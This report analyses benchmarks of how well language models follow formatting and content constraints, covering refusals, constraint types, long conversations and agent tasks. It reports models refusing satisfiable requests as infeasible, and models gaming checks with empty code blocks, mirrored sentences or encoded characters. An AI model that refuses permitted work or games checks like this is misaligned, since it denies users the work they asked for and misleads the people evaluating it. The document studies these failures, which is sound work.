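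### Large jumps between GPT and Claude releases on CSE

CSE shows the largest differences between successive releases, particularly for OpenAI's models. The all-pass rate was 18.8% for GPT-5.2, 23.2% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 64.2% for GPT-5.5. Their half-success counts (k*) were two, three and seven, respectively.

Much of the change was in how often the models refused. According to Vasileva, about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable requests were refusals, compared with 17% of GPT-5.5's and less than 1% of those by Llama, Grok and Gemini Flash-Lite. A ban on a single letter was a common trigger. GPT-5.2 failed that constraint 493 times, and in 443 of those cases it refused, calling the request infeasible and using the forbidden letter in its explanation. GPT-5.5 failed it only 58 times.

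Leaving the refused requests out gives a rough idea of how well the models did when they tried.

| CSE | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pass rate | 18.8% | 23.2% | 64.2% |
| Refusals as a share of failures | about 50% | about 50% | 17% |
| All-pass rate without refused requests (approximate) | 32% | 38% | 68% |

On this basis, refusals account for about 9 points of GPT-5.5's 45-point lead over GPT-5.2, and about 10 points of its 41-point lead over GPT-5.4 Pro. These figures probably overstate the effect of refusals, because the models are likely to have refused harder requests more often and would have failed many of them anyway.

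Refusals distort the per-constraint rate even more, because a short explanation of why a request is impossible fails most of the constraints. With eight constraints, GPT-5.4 Pro met 24.5% of them and the much older Llama 3.1 70B met 41.2%. Llama got partial credit because it almost always attempted an answer, but its overall all-pass rate was only half that of GPT-5.4 Pro. A refusal and a partly compliant answer both fail a user who needs every constraint met, though a refusal is easy to notice.

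IFBench shows a much smaller change over the same period, with only 2 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The longer lists in CSE can't explain all of the discrepancy, because GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 Pro by 21 points even on CSE requests with a single constraint (98.4% compared with 77.6%). The two tests also use different constraint types, and Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.4 rather than GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.5 probably improved a great deal on CSE's strict formal rules, partly by refusing less, but a 41-point gain in following constraints generally would have shown up on IFBench too. ComplexIF can't be used to check this because it includes none of the GPT-5 models.

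Claude's all-pass rate on CSE rose from 31.6% for Opus 4.6 to 49.6% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was no better with one constraint, meeting 78.9% compared with 80.3% for Opus 4.6, but it did better on longer lists. With six constraints, it met 78.0% of them, compared with 65.0% for Opus 4.6.

That comparison is uneven because Opus 4.7 had four times the output limit, and without the increase it ranked below Opus 4.6. Vasileva also left out 397 requests that got no usable response from Opus 4.7, including 340 blocked by Anthropic's safety filter. Counting all 397 as failures would lower its score to about 45%. The 18-point gain therefore shows how well Opus 4.7 can do with enough room to reason, but not how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

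## Which kinds of constraint are now met and which still fail

Much of the disagreement between tests comes from the kinds of constraint they use. In CSE, which tests up to twelve constraints per request, Vasileva found that 15 models produced a requested bullet list 99% of the time when it was the only constraint, but correctly stated the word count of their own text only 22% of the time. Models now rarely fail a constraint they can meet with a single choice when it is the only one. They often fail counts and ordering rules when other constraints are added, and most models still fail a few rules about exact lengths or letters even when there are no other constraints.

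### Three groups of constraint

CSE reports two pass rates for each type of constraint. The first covers requests where it is the only constraint. The second combines all checks of that type across requests with one to twelve constraints. Long lists count for more in the second rate because each type appears in them more often.

| CSE, average of 15 models, August 2026 | Alone | All list lengths |
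|---|---|---|
| **Met alone and usually kept in lists** | | |
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Bullet list with a set number of items | 99% | 67% |
| Table with a set number of rows and columns | 94% | 64% |
| **Met alone but often lost in lists** | | |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| First letters of the sentences spell a word | 99% | 50% |
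| Sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Each sentence starts with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |
| **Often failed even alone** | | |
| Avoid a given letter | 47% | 51% |
| Use no word twice | 47% | 28% |
| Sentence lengths form a palindrome, such as 8, 12, 8 words | 42% | 14% |
| Last words of the sentences begin with the letters of a hidden word | 39% | 20% |
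| Word count divisible by a given number | 24% | 22% |
| Text correctly states its own word count | 22% | 13% |

The boundaries between the groups are approximate. For example, a rule that every word be within a certain length is met 82% of the time when given alone and 47% of the time across all list lengths, so it falls between two groups.

Part of every drop in the right-hand column is unrelated to the particular constraint. When a model refuses a request or runs out of tokens, its response contains no bullet list and has the wrong number of paragraphs, but it usually passes a ban on digits or a particular word because it contains neither. CSE therefore somewhat overstates how well models follow prohibitions. The checkers also make mistakes. In a sample of failures on an ordering puzzle, about 27% of the responses had the right order in a layout the checker couldn't read.

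The models differ widely from these averages. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, met 98.4% of constraints given alone. The single-constraint requests cover the 36 types about evenly, so even if all of GPT-5.5's misses fell on one type, it would still have passed that type about 42% of the time. For this model, nearly everything in the bottom group has therefore moved up to the middle one. At the other extreme, Grok 4.1 avoided a forbidden word in 98.3% of responses when given only that constraint, but hid a word in the endings of its sentences in only 0.2% when given only that one.

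### Sentence counts since 2023

In Chen and Wan's 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the exact number of sentences requested in only about 30% of their paragraphs. In CSE, the average success rate of 15 models on this constraint rounds to 100%.

The tests show a clear improvement, but its size is uncertain because they used different prompts and different programs to count sentences. The average is also too high for any of the 15 models to have failed often, including Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. The failure that GPT-4 showed in most of its paragraphs in 2023 had therefore largely disappeared from some models within about a year, at least when the request had no other constraints.

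Models still often fail when they are given a list of constraints. The 54% pass rate over all list lengths is closer to the 2023 results than to the single-constraint score. This matters because a user who wants five sentences usually wants something else as well.

### Choices made once and rules that run through the text

Vasileva attributes the pattern to how long a model has to keep following a constraint. A model can include the word "solar" by writing it once, but to put its sentences in alphabetical order, it has to choose each opening word based on the one before, and one mistake breaks the rule.

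Each added constraint lowers the pass rate for constraints on structure and order by 7.3% of its single-constraint level, compared with 3.6% for constraints on words and letters. But these categories are rough. Making the first letters of the sentences spell a word counts as a constraint on letters, yet its pass rate falls by half.

Grouping constraints by how they work fits the results better. Tables, bullet lists, code blocks, data in a fixed layout and written-out sums keep 68% to 79% of their single-constraint success rate over all list lengths. Paragraph and sentence counts, alphabetical order, linked sentences and words spelled by first letters keep only 35% to 54%. Refusals and cut-off answers lower the rates for both groups, so they can't explain the difference.

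Tracking is one plausible reason. Another is that so many of CSE's constraints govern sentences and interfere with each other, while having little effect on a table. CSE doesn't separate these explanations, and both probably contribute.

Constraints are also harder to meet when they require planning. Models succeed 99% of the time when the first words of the sentences must supply the letters of a word, but 39% of the time when the last words must supply them. The number of letters to track is about the same, but a model can open a sentence with almost any word, while the last word has to fit everything before it in the sentence. ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 had the same trouble in 2023, when they included "house" in every sentence but seldom put it at the end.

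### What partial compliance measures

CSE's checkers also give each response a score from 0 to 1 for how nearly it met a constraint. A response of 48 words to a request for exactly 50 fails the check but scores about 0.96. Vasileva subtracts the pass rate from the average score and calls the result the comprehension-maintenance gap:

gap = average partial score − pass rate

For the rule against using any word twice, the average score is 78.6% and the pass rate 28.4%, a gap of 50.2 points. For a task that asks for a scene described as structured data, the gap is only 0.2 points, because responses either get it right or miss it altogether. Across the 36 types, those with larger gaps tend to have pass rates that fall more with each added constraint (the rank correlation between the gap and the slope of the pass rate is −0.58). Vasileva takes this as evidence that models understand these constraints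 but can't keep to them throughout a response.

The measure doesn't support a claim that strong. It uses pass rates from all list lengths, so a constraint whose pass rate falls sharply in long lists gets a larger gap partly because of that fall. How hard a constraint is to begin with predicts the decline almost as well, with a correlation of 0.57 in absolute value. Letter avoidance has a gap of 48.6 points but keeps 95% of its single-constraint pass rate in lists of eight or more.

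A model can get a high partial score without trying to follow the constraint. CSE includes deliberately impossible requests, and on these the models broke the letter ban about two-thirds of the time. Their average score for it was still 98.4%, because a text can contain the forbidden letter in several words and still consist mostly of other letters. A benchmark with partial credit can therefore make a model look far more compliant than it is.

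### Letters, words and tokens

A model processes text as tokens, each represented by a number from a fixed vocabulary. If "solar" is a single token, its number doesn't encode the five letters, so the model has to have learned the spelling from its training text, for example from word lists or passages that spell words out. A common word may be one token and a rare one three, so a model's position in the sequence doesn't determine how many words it has written.

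This helps explain why the models tested in CSE avoid a forbidden word 98% of the time but a forbidden letter only 47% of the time. Banning a word rules out one token or a few short sequences, while banning the letter "d" rules out thousands of tokens. Exact word and character counts are among the hardest constraints in the test, with pass rates that average at most 15% across all list lengths. Grok 4.1 never met an exact character count, even when it was the only constraint.

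Hidden spelling can't fully explain why models fail letter bans. Models can begin every sentence with a given letter (93% when that is the only constraint) and make first letters spell a word (99%), so they have access to at least the first letters of words. But a letter ban applies to every word. A model with a 1.5% chance of slipping on each word would complete a 50-word text without a slip 47% of the time (0.985⁵⁰), which matches CSE's average.

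That calculation gives the right pass rate but doesn't match where the errors occur. If the chance of an error were constant throughout the text, half of the failed responses would break the ban within roughly the first 40%. After excluding refusals and responses that broke the ban only by restating it, Vasileva examined 4,022 failures. Half of these broke the ban within the first 8% of the text, and 70.6% within the first fifth. The forbidden letters ranked between fifth and fifteenth in frequency, and each makes up roughly 2% to 7% of the letters in ordinary English, so a model that ignored the ban would usually break it within the first dozen words. Most of the failures therefore look like responses that never applied the ban, and fewer look like responses that stopped following it halfway.

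Scoring errors contribute to the early failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 produced nearly a quarter of these failures and often left out the answer tags, so some of their early slips may be in working notes rather than final answers. The pattern also varies between models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro typically first slipped 38% and 44% of the way through, about where the first slip would fall if the chance of error stayed constant, although these figures come from only 50 and 34 responses.

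A model that works with tokens can follow a letter ban. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.5 broke the ban only eight times, compared with 511 times for Llama 3.1 405B on almost the same requests.

Many users ask chatbots to avoid em dashes because chatbots use them so often. This request should be easier to follow than a letter ban, because only a few tokens in a typical vocabulary contain an em dash. But an em dash can go at almost any break in a sentence, so a model with a strong habit of using it has many chances to break the rule. Neither CSE nor the business-writing test MOSAIC includes this request. The closest measured case is IFEval's ban on commas, where Qwen3 did worse with thinking on, so general progress is weak evidence that a model will obey a punctuation ban.

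### Form and meaning

In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues tested the same 14 models on constraints on form and constraints on meaning, so the two sets of results can be compared. The models met 37.5% of the constraints checked by a program and 90.6% of the rubric items, which cover requirements such as tone, persona or audience.

The program-checked constraints are IFBench's unusual rules, and success varies widely from one family of rules to another. The results therefore don't show that models can write in the right tone but can't format a list.

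| ComplexIF constraint family | Average of 14 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 19.7% | 11.7%, 48.3% |
| Repeating text | 23.6% | 7.0%, 41.0% |
| Words | 33.4% | 16.4%, 68.9% |
| Counting | 41.4% | 31.4%, 71.4% |
| Ratios | 51.7% | 40.5%, 73.7% |
| Format | 53.1% | 32.0%, 73.2% |

The order resembles CSE's, with sentence rules near the bottom and format rules near the top, although the format rules here are stricter than a request for a bullet list. A seventh family of miscellaneous rules averages 21.5%. The best model passes more than twice as many format constraints as the worst.

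Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly failed a user's request for a poem in which each sentence starts with the last word of the one before. It made two of the three links correctly, but then ended a sentence with "sea" and opened the next with "Sea-light". The program rejected the response, though few readers would mind. CSE includes the same rule, and the 15 models tested there met it 86% of the time when it was the only constraint.

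Failures on constraints about meaning are rarer but can be more serious. Under the instructions in one rubric task, the model's knowledge of social media ended in early 2023, and it had to admit this if asked about anything later. When asked for the hashtags popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful persona, added an emoji and confidently described what it called the latest trends. It met five of the six rubric items but failed to admit its cutoff, a requirement that protected the user from outdated advice.

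### Everyday business writing

In MOSAIC, Purpura and colleagues gave models an average of 10.5 constraints per request, so its rates apply to constraints given as part of a list. They ran the test in November 2025, on models older than most of those in CSE.

| Share of responses that met the constraint, MOSAIC | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a given tone | 100% | 100% | 99% |
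| Respond in JSON | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No sentence over 25 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoid given keywords | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Organize the body into lists with dashes only | 99% | 42% | 66% |
| Reading-ease score between 70 and 80 | 81% | 54% | 60% |
| No unsupported superlatives | 69% | 71% | 75% |

The near-perfect scores partly reflect MOSAIC's lenient scoring. Some of the constraints also require only what a model would do anyway. A marketing email is normally positive, clear and free of contradictions without any instruction, so a score of 99% or 100% on those items is weak evidence that the instruction had an effect. Avoiding superlatives, by contrast, requires the model to depart from the usual style, because marketing copy is full of them.

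The reading-ease target is hard for another reason. The Flesch formula behind it depends on averages over the whole text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 · (words per sentence) − 84.6 · (syllables per word)

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores 73, inside the target range. With 1.5 syllables per word, it scores 65 and fails. One extra syllable in every ten words is enough to miss the target, and no single word causes the failure. A list of required product terms can easily add that many syllables, which fits the conflict between keywords and readability that Purpura and colleagues found.

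A model can fail at one format while handling another well. Llama 3.3 70B almost always produced dash lists, while DeepSeek-R1 8B did so in 7% of responses, yet both models returned valid JSON at least 97% of the time. A general formatting score would hide this difference, so anyone who depends on a particular layout has to test it with the model they plan to use.

### The same constraints in other languages

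Most evidence that simple constraints have become easy comes from English. Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicIFEval*, translated and adapted IFEval prompts into 14 Indic languages, and native speakers checked the results. On 321 prompts shared by all the languages, the all-pass rates under loose scoring were:

| Model | English | Average of 14 Indic languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3% | 87.5% |
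| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 72.0% |

The strongest models fail roughly two to three times as often outside English. Models still follow format constraints well. They are also good at leaving out a given word, but have much more trouble including one, whether once or a set number of times. In CSE's English requests, models did both almost perfectly when each was the only constraint.

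Language differences may explain part of this. In a language with many word endings, the form that fits the sentence may not match the exact form the program checks for. Jayakumar and colleagues also point out that keywords translated from English can be unnatural, and that a rule such as starting with a particular word can clash with the language's word order. A ban avoids these problems because the model can choose any other wording. The lower scores therefore reflect both weaker compliance and constraints that are harder to meet in those languages.

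### Which constraint gives way in a conflict

CSE's impossible requests show which constraint models keep when they can't keep both. In one type, the user bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". The models included the required words 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the request, and obeyed the letter ban at most 7% of the time. When a request banned digits and also required numbers written in digits, they obeyed the ban in 84% to 91% of responses and included the numbers in at most 4%.

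Vasileva describes these as stable priorities, but a model could produce the same results without weighing the constraints against each other. Ordinary prose about telephones contains the required word and plenty of other words with an "e". Ordinary prose also contains few digits, so a model that wrote a normal paragraph, or refused, would appear to have chosen the ban on digits. Either way, the user gets a response that satisfies whichever constraint is easier to meet and often doesn't mention that meeting both was impossible.

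### Passing the check and missing the point

Some responses pass a constraint without giving the user what they wanted. One CSE constraint requires an exact number of code blocks, the boxed sections chatbots use for computer code. In 82.4% of the responses that passed it, every block was empty. The share was 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

The constraint's pass rate over all list lengths is 67%. If the check had required the code blocks to contain something, the rate would have been about 12%, which would move the constraint from the easiest group in the test to the hardest. The empty blocks are partly due to the request, because an essay about renewable energy has no obvious use for code, so leaving them empty is reasonable. The models might well fill the blocks if the task called for a program.

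Copying is another shortcut. When sentence lengths had to form a palindrome, 19.4% of passing responses repeated their own sentences in reverse order, which guarantees that the lengths match. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 83.3% of its passing responses, and no Claude model did so in more than 8%.

A request for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards shows how this affects a score. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted a text in its thinking, counted the words, noticed errors and revised. But its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs were off by one and the response failed. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing four sentences and then repeating the first three in reverse order, though the repetition made the text unpleasant to read.

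Other shortcuts were rare. Ten responses got around the ban on repeated words by writing some characters as computer codes, so that the program no longer counted the words as repeats. Six responses met two rules that the test's designer had classed as impossible to combine, one requiring steadily changing sentence lengths and the other requiring alternating short and long sentences. They did this by stopping after two sentences, which is a valid solution.

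## Constraints that must hold across long outputs, conversations and tool use

A company may give its chatbot dozens of rules and expect it to follow them all throughout every conversation. Models from 2026 can include thousands of required words in one report, but they are much less reliable when a constraint has to last. In a test with 50-turn conversations, models became more likely to break even a single constraint as the conversation went on. In a strict test of tool use, no model completed more than 20% of the tasks.

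### Hundreds of required words

In the IFScale test, a model must write a business report that includes a list of ordinary words, such as "customer" and "revenue". A program looks for exact matches, so "customers" doesn't count. Jaroslawicz and colleagues introduced the test in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) and ran 20 models on lists of up to 500 words. The best models included 68% of the words on the longest list.

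Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, summarizes three ways in which the models declined as the list grew:

- Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a critical number of words, then got worse quickly and became less consistent.
- GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a roughly steady rate.
- GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, with their steepest losses early on.

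IFScale reports per-constraint rates, so it doesn't show how often a report included every required word. At a rate of 68%, a report omits 160 of 500 required words on average, and even at 99% it omits five.

Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first ran three of the original models, which scored within 3 points of their published results on short lists and within about 10 points on lists of 500 words. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize drew longer lists from a vocabulary of 10,000.

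| Model | Performance on longer lists, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Starts to omit words at about 750 and omits nearly half at 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Includes about half at 5,000; its provider's safety filter also blocks some requests |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Does very well up to 5,000, then often uses up its output limit on reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | Includes 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000, then sometimes stops partway and declines to finish |

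Arize concludes that the best models became nearly ten times better at following instructions in a year, but its data support a narrower claim about including words. The data come from a company blog post and cover few runs per model (92 calls for GPT-5.5 and 56 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, across all list lengths).

Including a word is also one of the easiest constraints in CSE, and a model with required words left over can write another sentence to include them. Most other constraints restrict text the model has already written. With CSE's mixed constraints, GPT-5.5's half-success count is seven and DeepSeek V4 Pro's is three, although both can include hundreds of words without omitting any. The number of constraints alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a request is.

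When the rules are more varied, models stop following all of them much sooner. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, all five models broke at least one rule in practically every response. A single violation is enough to fail a response, so the models may still have followed most of the rules.

### Rules that apply again and again

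A model can meet a requirement to include a word by using it once, but it has to follow a spelling rule every time the rule applies. Kutomanov built a test around this difference. The model copies a meaningless text and replaces certain words with others, according to a list of rules. Each place where a rule applies counts as a separate trial with one correct result.

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could apply 37 or 38 such rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 at the highest density of replacements. Requests had an average of 217 trials each, so a typical response at 95% accuracy would contain about 11 wrong replacements.

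Long outputs are therefore harder even for a model whose error rate doesn't rise with length. If a model follows a rule in 99.5% of paragraphs and its errors are independent, it will follow the rule throughout 95% of ten-paragraph answers but only 37% of 200-paragraph reports.

Language models also follow requirements less reliably as their output gets longer. LongGenBench, which Kutomanov describes, tests this with texts of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens that must meet requirements at particular places. A program or judge can check each place separately, so a falling score doesn't just reflect a greater number of chances to fail. Models began to depart noticeably from the requirements after about 4,000 tokens, and did so more as they approached 16,000. Qwen2-72B, a 2024 model, met only 24.0% of these requirements in its 16,000-token texts.

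Some of these failures have little to do with any one requirement. When the target rose to 32,000 tokens, the share of required parts that Qwen2-72B wrote at all fell from 94.3% to 66.2%. About 45% of the long answers degenerated into repetition. A model that stops early or gets stuck in a loop fails every requirement for the text that should have followed. These results come from older models. The gains on IFScale suggest that newer models can sustain longer texts, but IFScale doesn't test whether they put anything in the right place.

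### Conversations of up to ten turns

In a conversation, a user can set a constraint in one message and expect it to hold in every later response. Multi-IF (2024), an early test of this, extends IFEval prompts to three turns in eight languages. It adds one constraint at the second turn and another at the third, while the earlier ones stay in force. All 14 models did worse with each turn. The score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. According to Kutomanov's summary, models increasingly broke constraints they had met in earlier turns.

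Multi-IF can't show whether conversation length caused this, because the number of constraints rises with every turn. Xu and colleagues varied the two separately in ComplexIF and found no decline between four and ten user turns. The share of models that solved a task rose by 0.53 percentage points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the data are compatible with no change. The result was similar for tasks with one, two and three constraints. Models also met constraints given in the opening message as often as those given just before the final response.

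ComplexIF may make it easier to remember the user's rules than it is in practice. A strong model wrote the earlier replies, and those replies follow the rules in the one program-checked conversation that Xu and colleagues print. The model being tested writes only the last reply, so it can copy the pattern in the earlier ones. In an ordinary conversation, a model sees its own earlier replies, including any that broke a rule.

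Xu and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the design. Every task states its first constraint in the opening message, so the time since the user stated that constraint always equals the length of the conversation. If a longer conversation helped models in some way and an older constraint hurt them, the two effects could cancel out.

### Conversations of fifty turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested much longer conversations in *SEQUOR*. They extracted constraints from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and removed those that most responses would satisfy anyway. They had a model write 50 everyday questions for each of 200 invented users. The tested models answered every question, and a judge model checked each response against the constraints in force at that turn.

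The table shows how far the all-pass rate fell between turn 1 and turn 50. (Canaverde and colleagues write the drops as percentages, which appear to be percentage points.)

| Constraints in force | Average drop | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, set in the first turn | 26 | up to 12 |
| Three, all set in the first turn | 38 | 25 |
| One at first, with two more added later | 63 | 40 |
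| Random mix of additions and replacements | 27 | 9 |

The drop of 63 points overstates the harm done by adding constraints gradually. These conversations start with one constraint and end with three, so some of the drop comes from having more constraints to satisfy. Conversations that had all three from the start are a fairer comparison. Once the third constraint was added, at turn 11 or turn 21 depending on the version, models did worse than when they had received all three at the start.

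The judge probably makes the absolute scores too low. Canaverde and colleagues tested it on responses that other models had written either to satisfy a constraint or to break it. It accepted fewer than 1% of the violations but rejected 11.5% of the responses meant to comply. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because the researchers checked only a sample of the test responses by hand. If the judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of compliant responses, and its errors were independent, it would fail almost a third of the responses that met all three constraints. But it scores each turn separately, so a constant error rate wouldn't make scores decline from turn to turn.

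SEQUOR's result is consistent with the flat result in ComplexIF. A drop of 26 points over 49 turns is about half a point per turn. If the decline were steady, models would lose only 3 points between the fourth turn and the tenth, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would lose 1.5. A loss of about 2 points over that range is within ComplexIF's margin of error, so the test is too short to detect a strong model's slow decline.

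SEQUOR tested 11 models, none of them flagships. Ten have openly available weights, and several of those are small. The other, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is one of Google's lighter models. In the random mix, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the largest Qwen3 model stayed above 70% throughout, while most of the others ended below 60%. The best models of late 2026 may keep following the constraints for much longer, but these sources contain no measurements of that.

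### Forgetting and accumulation

When a model stops following an earlier instruction, the instruction is usually still in the text the model receives, though users often say the model "forgot" it. At each turn, the model has to find the instruction among a growing number of messages and apply it to a new question. Compliance could decline because the model fails to do this or because it has too many constraints to satisfy together.

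Compliance fell by 26 points when there was only ever one constraint, so the number of constraints can't explain the drop. The age of the constraint or the length of the conversation must be responsible, and SEQUOR helps to separate the two. When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, the models' average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation, so a long history didn't stop models from following a new instruction. However, accuracy then fell faster than it had at the start.

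An experiment from 2024 supports this. It used MMMT-IF, a benchmark of conversations about images with up to 20 turns and as many as six constraints in force. Kutomanov reports that repeating all the constraints at the end of the input raised the share of constraints the models followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points. The models were therefore able to follow many of the constraints they had been breaking.

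For some models, part of the decline may have occurred because the constraint was no longer in the input. When a conversation exceeded a model's input limit, Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest messages, which could include the one that set the constraint. This can't explain the whole decline, because in the random mix every constraint in force was at most 15 turns old and the average still fell by 27 points.

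Age alone doesn't explain the results for gradual additions, though. At turn 21 of the version that adds a constraint every ten turns, the three constraints are 20, ten and zero turns old, whereas in the conversations that set all three at the start, each is 20 turns old. If only age mattered, models should do better when constraints are added gradually, but they did worse. The model's own replies may be part of the reason. By turn 21 it has written 20 replies without the third constraint, and it may keep to that pattern. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty retaining earlier constraints or working out how to combine them with new ones, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

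The number of constraints explains most of the difficulty over a few turns. Over dozens of turns, models also stop applying constraints that they could still satisfy if the user repeated them. The two problems compound in the many long conversations where the user keeps adding requirements.

EvolIF, a 2026 test by Jia, Shen and colleagues, measures endurance instead of accuracy at a fixed turn. It keeps adding and changing topics and constraints, and ends the conversation once the model has failed several turns in a row, as Xu and colleagues describe it. A score of this kind exaggerates differences between models. If a model fails each turn independently with probability f, the expected number of turns before r failures in a row is:

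expected turns = (f⁻ʳ − 1) / (1 − f)

If a conversation ends after three failures in a row and failures are independent, a model that fails 40% of turns would last about 24 turns on average, and one that fails 20% would last 155, more than six times as long. The SEQUOR results suggest that failures cluster, since a model that has lost a constraint tends to need a new instruction to recover, and clustering would end the conversation sooner.

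### Why one early mistake can spoil a whole task

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, often through tool calls, which are requests to other programs such as a timetable or a payment service. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train for under €80, to get approval before paying and to make no more than six tool calls. An early violation can then do damage in several ways:

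- If the agent searches for the wrong date, it can carry out every later step correctly and still book a useless ticket.
- If it uses five calls on searches, it can't both reserve a seat and pay for it.
- If it pays before asking for approval, nothing it does afterwards can satisfy that constraint.

A model can revise a draft in its thinking before the user sees it, but it can't change a payment it has already made. Strict scoring also makes mistakes count more, because a single violation fails the task even when no later step depends on it.

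Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail, but it can sometimes recover. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes 36% of 20-step tasks without a mistake. If it can notice and repair half of its mistakes, it completes 60% with no uncorrected mistakes, the same share as if it made half as many mistakes and repaired none.

Vasileva reports that no model completed more than 20% of tasks while respecting every constraint in CCTU, a March 2026 test of tool use under constraints. The result covers only models available at the time, which didn't include GPT-5.5. The failure rate could be lower in ordinary use, where a user might not notice or mind a minor violation.

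An agent's instructions can be long enough to cause trouble even before it takes any steps. *AGENTIF* (2025) uses instructions from real agent applications, which average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints. Some constraints apply only under a certain condition, and others require the model to follow a tool's description. The best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions in full. A model could score that low even if it met about nine in ten constraints, because each instruction contains so many. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting a task into parts with shorter instructions, which reduces the number of constraints that must hold at once, although every part still has to succeed.

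### Code with up to four levels of constraints

Code shows the same dependence on early choices within a single response. MultiCodeIF, the test in *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), starts with a programming task that has one constraint and adds one more at each of three further levels. The published results by level cover constraints on data structures, the forms in which a program stores its data. A task might require a stack, then particular operations on it, then a maximum size.

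| All-pass rate, data-structure constraints, 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 35.2% | 26.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.3% | 37.6% | 24.8% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.2% | 35.8% | 23.6% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.8% | 30.9% | 20.6% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.8% | 21.8% | 16.4% | 10.9% |

The paper's abstract presents the fall from 54.5% to 18.8% as a general result, but it is GPT-4o's result for this one category. The share of individual constraints GPT-4o met fell much less, from 54.5% to 42.4%. If its misses had been independent, it would have met all four constraints about 3% of the time, roughly a sixth of the measured 18.8%. It makes sense that the misses cluster so strongly, because a program that never creates a stack also can't perform the required operations on it, while one with the right structure has a good chance of meeting the other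 constraints.

The paper also argues that the added constraints level out the differences between strong and weak models. The gap between the best and worst model does shrink, from 13.4 to 9.7 percentage points, but the ratio of their success rates grows from 1.3 with one constraint to 1.9 with four.

Code, unlike a payment, can usually be revised several times before anyone uses it. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o which constraint their code had broken and asked them to revise it, up to four times.

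| Share of tasks that pass | First attempt | After one repair | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0% | 71.2% | 76.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 70.6% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 78.6% |

Four rounds fixed 55% of Claude's failures and 44% of GPT-4o's, with little gain from the last round. The first-attempt scores match the two models' averages on single-constraint tasks, so the experiment probably doesn't show how well repair works when meeting one constraint can break another. The experiment also depends on a checker that can identify the violation. Without one, a user would have to find the broken constraint before asking the model to fix it.
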